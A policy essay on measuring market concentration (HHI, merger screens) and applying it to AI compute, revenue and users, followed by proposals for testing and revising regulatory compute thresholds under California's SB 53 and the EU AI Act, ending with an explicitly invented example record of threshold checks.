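Economists have studied the first target the longest. Many once compared industries, found higher profits in the concentrated ones and concluded that concentration let firms overcharge. Harold Demsetz suspected that the higher profits had another cause. Essential Scholars (2023) traces his suspicion to a claim he heard at the University of Chicago that General Motors, then by far the largest US carmaker, was the only one making money. If concentration had let carmakers raise prices, the smaller ones should have profited too.

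Two hypothetical industries both sell their product for $10. In the first, one firm makes it for $6 and has 60% of sales, while four others make it for $9 and have 10% each. In the second, five firms make it for $9 and have 20% each. The first industry has a concentration index of 4,000 and an average profit of $2.80 per unit, against 2,000 and $1 in the second. The more concentrated industry is more profitable, but its customers pay the same price. The profits of the higher-cost firms help distinguish this case from one in which firms use their market power to raise prices. Those firms earn $1 per unit in both industries, but would earn $3 in the first if its firms had pushed the price up to $12.

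*Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (Demsetz, 1973) looked for signs of efficiency, the rival variable here, in industry data. Large firms earned more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, but small firms did not, which is good evidence against the simple reading of the profit figures. It doesn't show that every large firm profited by being efficient, because a firm that kept its rivals small and unprofitable, perhaps by tying up the supply of chips, would produce the same pattern.

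Timothy Bresnahan raised a different problem in a 1989 survey of the field. Market power is the gap between a firm's price and the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts don't record that cost, so accounting profits are a poor measure of market power.

In *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019), Syverson argues that concentration alone generally doesn't show whether competition is getting stronger or weaker. Suppose two firms each sell half of a product at $12 because customers rarely compare prices. A comparison website appears, the cheaper producer takes 80% of sales, and the price falls to $9.50. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 5,000 to 6,800 because competition has become stronger. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton made a related objection in 2019 to regressions of prices or profits on concentration. Demand, costs and entry determine concentration as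 well as prices and profits, so the regression coefficient doesn't measure the effect of concentration on prices. They recommend studying industries one at a time.

The usual measures also have poor convergent validity. Across 60 US industries, estimates of markups, returns on capital and the share of the four largest firms are only weakly correlated with one another.

Economists still disagree about what this implies for policy. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, Miller (2024) reviewed long-run studies of individual industries and found that technology mattered a great deal, but the studies did not point to weak antitrust enforcement as a cause of growing market power. A writer in The Sling accused Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, two economists who also favor industry studies, of dismissing a growing body of evidence on concentration.

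### The defense of the index as a merger screen

A merger screen avoids much of this criticism because it compares one market before and after one event, not industries with different costs and customers. Nocke and Whinston ask how far the merging firms' costs would have to fall to leave customers no worse off. In the *Cournot* model, where firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to make, the answer for two firms of equal size is

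required cost saving = *s* ÷ (*e* − *s*),

where *s* is each firm's share and *e* is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With shares of 10% and *e* = 1.5, the saving is 0.10 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 7%.

The other firms' shares do not appear in the formula. If a single firm has the remaining 80% of the market, the index after the merger is 6,800. If eight firms share it equally, the index is 1,200. The merger adds 200 points and needs a 7% saving in both cases, yet the agencies would presume harm only in the first.

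Nocke and Whinston therefore recommend screening mergers on the change in the index and ignoring its level. They also simulated mergers between beer brands in local US markets, using a more realistic model of demand. The cost saving needed to keep customers from being harmed again depended strongly on the change in the index, and knowing the level as well added little. If mergers typically cut costs by 3%, they began to harm customers when the change passed 150 to 200 points.

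This supports the agencies' threshold for the change in concentration, about 100 points, more than their threshold for its level, 1,800. They adopted both figures in 1982, raised the level to 2,500 in 2010 and brought back 1,800 in 2023. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, Donald Trump's first choice to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in his second term, kept the 2023 guidelines. Nocke and Whinston found that the 1982 thresholds would have left beer drinkers worse off on balance unless mergers cut costs by at least 5%.

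The evidence covers only simulated mergers in one industry, and only price rises that the merged firm would choose by itself. The level of concentration could still matter where a few firms might tacitly agree not to undercut one another. Real enforcement records can't easily settle the question, because only 29 of the 1,359 cases that the FTC examined closely between 1996 and 2011 involved a change in concentration below 100 points. Harmful mergers below that line would mostly have gone unseen, like dangerous models below a compute threshold.

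An AI regulator who tracks market shares usually has no merger to examine, so they can use only the level of the index, which has weaker support than the change in the index from a merger.

### Who leads in AI

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Using the same data, Epoch AI calculated that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

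OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so ranking companies by use gives quite a different picture from ranking them by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The order of the first two is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

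Sales give another order. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported. Park, on the news site Forkast, gives $6.7 billion for OpenAI. The State of AI, an industry site, estimates $7 billion to $8 billion for OpenAI and notes that Anthropic has roughly a twentieth as many users. Treating the two companies as if they were the whole market makes the bases easy to compare:

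| Basis | Date | OpenAI relative to Anthropic | HHI of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | December 2025 | 1.5 times | 5,180 |
| Revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.6 times | 5,350 |
| Users | Mid-2026 | 20 times | 9,090 |

The first two rows have nearly the same index but different leaders. The HHI depends on the sizes of the shares and not on who holds them, so a regulator who compared only the indices would miss the reversal.

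The dates probably don't explain it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If capacity grew at the same rates, OpenAI would still have had about 1.3 times as much capacity as Anthropic in mid-2026. More likely, the companies sell different things to different people, which also means that neither the share of revenue nor the share of users is the "true" one.

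As in the software example, the result depends on how the market is defined. Among the five laboratories, use of computing power gives an HHI of about 2,220, which counts as highly concentrated. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together used less than half of the world's supply. If the market is defined as all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the five contribute only about 330 points to the index. The total then depends on who uses the remaining computing power, which goes to social media feeds, advertising and smaller developers, among other uses.

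A rental deal can concentrate the use of chips without changing who owns them. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Applied to the December 2025 figures, the deal would raise the five-laboratory index by about 140 points, more than the threshold for a merger. The deal resembles the event-based tests that economists use, because it changed use and left ownership alone. An index of use captures this kind of consolidation, which an index of ownership misses, but it doesn't show that the landlord could decline to renew.

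A company's share of AI chips can differ from its share of the AI cloud market. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power but has no cloud business, and about half of Google's computing power goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds but does not estimate their market shares, so calculating an HHI for AI cloud services would require guessing them.

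Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia accounts for about 91% of mentions of AI chips in research papers. Yet Google's own chips made up almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so Nvidia's share of computing power can't have been much above 80%. Papers are a reasonable guide to what published researchers use, but a poor guide to what happens inside the largest companies, which publish less of their best work.

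### What falling prices can show

AI prices have fallen steeply, whereas one might expect them to stay high if a few developers had great power to raise them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴ ≈ 8% of the original, roughly a 13-fold fall. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing power.

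Falling prices rule out a market in which developers keep the whole benefit of better technology, but they don't show how much developers keep. If an answer costs $10 to produce and sells for $12, the developer keeps 17% of the price. If better methods cut the cost to $1 and the price to $2, customers pay a sixth of what they did, but the developer now keeps half. A regulator would need to know developers' running costs to tell a competitive market from this one.

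The estimate also isn't an average of what customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. Somebody who always buys the newest model may see no fall in price. The rate also varies with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Spending on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, raises the opposite puzzle. The State of AI reports that Anthropic collected 65% of the spending in return for 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was therefore

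(65 ÷ 30) ÷ (35 ÷ 70) ≈ 4.3

times everybody else's. This could be market power, or Anthropic's models could simply do more with each token. Comparing the cost of a finished task would help to separate the two.

Prices further up the supply chain have risen instead. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which it attributes to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A shortage raises prices regardless of how many suppliers there are.

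### Entry, switching and shared ownership

Even a firm with a large share has little power over prices if others can quickly match its product. One test of how quickly AI developers can do this is the progress of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by four months. A developer who overcharges for a given level of ability can therefore expect a rival within months. But the developer may have a newer model by then, which gives it another four months of monopoly on the newest abilities. The lag is also longer in some fields, such as cyberattack skills, where Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months.

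Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Revenue is consistent with this argument, since China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But low revenue is weak evidence, because a free model can hold down other developers' prices even if it earns its maker nothing. A better check is whether closed developers cut prices when a comparable open model appears, and cut them more for the tasks that model does well.

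*Switching costs* are whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time spent rewriting software. They affect how many sales a firm loses when it raises its price, and that number gives a direct estimate of market power. For a firm that sets its price to maximize current profit,

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%.

A developer that would lose 5% of its sales if it raised its price by 1% has a margin of 20%, and one that would lose 2% has a margin of 50%. A regulator could estimate the loss from past price changes, though not from a gateway's customers alone, since they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The formula would be misleading for a developer that is pricing low to win customers it hopes to lock in, because its margin today is a poor guide to what it could charge in three years.

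Market shares also ignore investments between competitors. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, while all three sell AI services of their own. Suppose that a company with 20% of a market buys a 15% stake in a rival with 30%, and gets no say in how the rival is run. It now has a reason to compete less hard, because it earns 15% of whatever profit the rival gains. Economists can add this to the HHI as

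0.15 × 20 × 30 = 90 points,

compared with 1,200 for a full merger. If the investor can influence the rival's prices, the right figure is higher. The adjustment measures an incentive, so the regulator still has to check whether the investor acts on it.

### Checks for the other three targets

These price tests don't help with outages, where the regulator needs to know what would stop working if a supplier failed. That may have little to do with the supplier's market share. A cloud company with half the market might cause few failures if its customers can move elsewhere within minutes, while a small company that handles log-ins for everyone could stop the whole market. Anthropic's model Claude is available on all three big clouds and runs on three kinds of chip, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. This makes Anthropic less dependent than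 a list of its main suppliers would suggest, but only if the other suppliers have spare capacity when one fails. Records of real outages would show how much service continued.

For similar mistakes, the HHI has a useful interpretation. Divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two purchases picked at random, each weighted by its size, come from the same firm. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, that chance is 0.30. If different firms' models made unrelated mistakes, the index would be a fair measure of how widely users share errors. But the *Hidden Clones* study found that the errors of image-and-text models from different families correlated at 0.53. Counting two users of the same model as 1 and two users of different models as 0.53, the average is

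0.30 + 0.70 × 0.53 ≈ 0.67.

With ten equal firms, the average correlation is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.53 ≈ 0.58. The HHI falls by two thirds, from 3,000 to 1,000, but the average correlation falls by only about a seventh. A regulator worried about shared mistakes would learn more by testing the models on the same questions than by calculating the HHI.

Political and military power is the hardest target to check because it has no agreed measure. Shares of computing power are a common substitute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Yet GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the best cyberattack skills of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index and trails the closed frontier by only six to seven months. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China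 account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a database of notable models. An HHI by country would combine those shares into one number that would stay the same if the two countries swapped shares.

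## Writing the checks into a rule and acting when one fails

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both provide for updating their compute thresholds, but neither sets a test that a threshold could fail. Without one, a regulator who learns that a threshold mostly tracks budgets can ignore the finding, and a company that dislikes the threshold can call any weak correlation a failure. To prevent both, a rule should contain more than its indicator:

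- the target and its rivals, as in the specification for a compute threshold
- each test, with the results that count as passing and failing
- the data that developers have to supply
- who runs the tests, and how often
- what the regulator must do after a failure

The rule should also cover inconclusive results. Suppose it requires compute to correlate with harm scores at 0.5 or more, and the estimate is 0.6 with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.75. The regulator should treat this result as inconclusive and keep the threshold in force while collecting more data.

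How often to test depends on how fast the threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a threshold aimed at a fixed capability will be 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times too high after a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, so the threshold would be 2^(12/16) ≈ 1.7 times too high. A yearly test seems reasonable at either rate, with an extra one after a major disclosure such as Anthropic's in December 2026.

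### What California and the EU have to review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change three definitions in SB 53. The California Department of Technology lists their aims. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced ones. The department must take five factors into account:

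- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early developers can tell whether a definition covers them
- how simple that is to work out
- whether outsiders can verify it

None of these requires evidence that models above 10^26 operations are more dangerous than models below. The last three are about convenience, so a threshold unrelated to danger, such as one based on the number of letters in a model's name, would also do well on them.

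The department may still look for evidence about risk, because it must assess "recent evidence and developments relevant to the purposes of this chapter" under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, and those purposes include managing catastrophic risk. But the stated aim is to keep up with the frontier, so a department that followed it literally could raise the threshold as models grew, regardless of what smaller models could now do.

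The department also left the most useful figures out of its evidence. It accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026 and told people not to include confidential information, and most developers consider their compute figures confidential.

Only the legislature can act on the department's conclusions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). According to LegiPlex, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition every year.

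The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. Its aim is similar to California's. The Commission explains in a Q&A that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

The Commission has research to draw on. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on subjects including compute thresholds and safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, because some risks, such as those from bias, become serious only with wide use. Reach is a good candidate for a second indicator, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes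 it. But Article 51 doesn't oblige the Commission to act on any of these studies.

Providers can also challenge how the EU's threshold applies to a particular model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider has to show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. Each successful challenge identifies a false alarm, so the Commission should count them. But it shouldn't adjust the threshold based on challenges alone, because no provider will challenge the Commission for leaving its model out, so the threshold would only rise.

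### Who can check

ARI, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 partly fill this gap.

The first law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The organizations may charge developers market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones starting in 2029. The auditors check whether a company has the internal controls it needs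 to comply with state law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brings forward the deadlines for setting up both schemes to May and December 2027.

Neither law provides for checking the compute threshold itself. An auditor could confirm that a developer counts its operations properly without assessing whether the count is a good guide to danger.

The verifiers' risk assessments could supply the harm scores such a check needs, but SB 813 makes hiring a verifier voluntary, so developers who expect good results will be more likely to hire one. Verifiers may also use different methods. If a lenient verifier mostly tests rich developers' models and a strict one mostly tests start-ups' models, their difference in strictness will look like an effect of budget. The state could prevent this by giving every verifier a few common tests to run. The report the Governor of California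 released in November recommends mandatory independent testing, which would end the self-selection.

Both laws are looser than their drafts in relevant ways. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke a verifier's status if new technology made its methods obsolete, according to the California Legislature's *SB 813*. The final law doesn't list obsolete methods among the grounds for suspension, though the state must keep its own criteria up to date. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit.

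At the federal level, outsiders can check even less. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

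Parts of a test can reasonably be kept secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and some questions about weapons might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the target, the pass marks or the error rates, which outsiders need to judge whether a test measures the right thing. The secrecy is also uneven, because the large companies have read the framework and open-source developers largely have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The companies with the most reason to prepare for the tests can therefore do so, and independent researchers can't tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or good preparation.

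The office that chose a threshold has a reason to find that it works, so someone else should run the tests. The office can collect the data, since it has the legal power to demand them, and an outside team can analyze them.

### Five responses to a failure

From mildest to most severe, a regulator can:

1. *Move the line.* This suits a threshold that still ranks models well but has become too high or too low, for example because training has become more efficient.
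2. *Add a second indicator.* This suits a threshold whose misses have something in common that compute doesn't reflect, such as specialized biology data.
3. *Narrow the claim.* If compute predicts harm scores among language models but not among protein models, the rule should say that the threshold covers only language models. Protein models then need an indicator of their own.
4. *Replace the indicator.* This is the right response when another measure does better on the same tests and compute adds nothing once that measure is known. Running both for a year would show whether the new one works on models that nobody used to choose it.
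5. *Retire the indicator.* If no measure sorts models better than chance, the regulator can test all of them, test a random sample, or name individual models after an investigation.

None of these responses removes the duties automatically. A failed check shows that the threshold sorts models badly, which doesn't make the models above it safe. Suppose 30 of 300 models are dangerous and a threshold picks out 40 models no better than chance. Testing those 40 would still catch about four dangerous models, and lifting the duty to test would let those four be released untested. If the threshold failed because it missed too many dangerous models, lifting duties would make the problem worse.

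Ending duties automatically when an indicator fails a check would also give developers a reason to corrupt the data. They supply much of it, so a developer could escape its duties by reporting inaccurate compute figures until the correlation disappeared. Duties should end only through a separate decision, based on evidence that the models concerned don't need them.

### Demands for proof as a way to delay

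Opponents of a rule can always ask for more evidence that its indicator works, and collecting that evidence takes time. If proving that it works requires test results from about 41 models, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.70, and experts can test ten models a year, collecting the results would delay the rule by about four years.

Such objections can be sincere and partly right. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its strict rules depended on a model's size and took too little account of how risky the model's uses were, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This was a reasonable objection to the bill's validity, but it delayed a rule without producing a better indicator. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by training compute.

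Ziosi and coauthors call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to resolve it, since the law requires companies to disclose evidence that later rules can use. This is a reason to start with an imperfect indicator and test it while it is in force.

Several provisions would make demands for validity tests harder to abuse. The duties should start on a fixed date, whether or not the first tests are complete. Anyone who wants to remove an indicator should have to propose an alternative, which could be random testing, and show that it does better on the same tests. If a developer withholds its compute figure, the regulator should treat the model as above the threshold. These provisions would also keep a bad indicator in place for a while, so the rule needs deadlines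 for the regulator to respond when an indicator fails a test.

### What the checks would cost

A threshold that may change every year makes it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to them. Developers plan training runs months ahead, so a new threshold should apply only to runs that start at least six months after it is announced. At Epoch's rate, the delay lets the threshold drift by a further factor of 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7, which the regulator can offset by setting the new threshold lower.

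Published tests would also make the law clearer. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". If the regulator stated a target and pass marks, companies would at least know what it means by systemic risk.

The largest administrative cost is testing models below the threshold. If one expert test costs $100,000, testing a random sample of 80 models a year costs $8 million. The regulator should pay, because many of these models will come from small firms that the rule is meant to spare. Staff may be scarcer than money. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

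The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because it feared that a separate California system would add to regulatory fragmentation. Separate checks in every state would be wasteful, but California and New York use the same compute threshold, so they could share one check and get a larger sample.

Trade secrets need more care. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. For validity checks, developers could give exact compute figures to the regulator and the outside team, who would publish only the correlations and error rates. Even averages can reveal confidential figures when a group is small. If a category contains two models from different developers, each developer can use the average and its own figure to calculate the other's.

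### A model record

This invented record covers the second year of a compute threshold.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| Decision | Which models experts must test before release |
| Target | Increase in the share of science graduates who can complete a fixed set of attack-related tasks when they use the model; 10 percentage points or more counts as dangerous |
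| Rivals | Developer's budget; release date |
| Data | Compute and spending figures from developers; expert tests of all 44 models above the line and a random 80 of the 240 below |
| Who runs the checks | A university team chosen by the national statistics office, with no funding from AI companies |
| Schedule | Every January, and within 60 days of a major disclosure |
| Reading the results | Pass if the whole 95% interval meets the mark, fail if none of it does, otherwise unresolved |
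| After a failure | The office publishes its response within 90 days; existing duties continue |

| Check | Mark | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of compute with harm scores | At least 0.5 | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.78) | Passed |
| The same, among developers with similar budgets | Above 0 | 0.34 (0.13 to 0.52) | Passed |
| The same, among models from the same half-year | Above 0 | 0.15 (−0.06 to 0.35) | Unresolved |
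| Share of dangerous models that fall below the line | At most 10% | 33% (14% to 55%) | Failed |

The experts found 18 dangerous models above the line and three in a sample of a third of the models below it. That suggests about 9 of 27 dangerous models probably fell below the line. Even if the sample happened to include every dangerous model below the line, that is still 3 of 21, or 14%, which is over the limit.

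The office considered two responses. Lowering the line to 10^24 would cover all three missed models, but 35 of the 80 sampled models lie between that and the current line, so experts would have about 105 more models to test. A cheap automated biology test also picked out all three and flagged only eight of the 80. Using it on every model below the current line would add about 24 expert tests.

The office therefore adds the biology test as a second trigger from 1 July. The 44 models above the line remain subject to the existing duties, and the three dangerous models below it become subject to them immediately. The team will combine this year's models with next year's for the unresolved check.

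The office chose the biology test after seeing which models it had to catch, so the team will draw a new random sample in January from models that neither trigger flags. If the two triggers together also fail the 10% limit, the office must lower the line to 10^24 as well.
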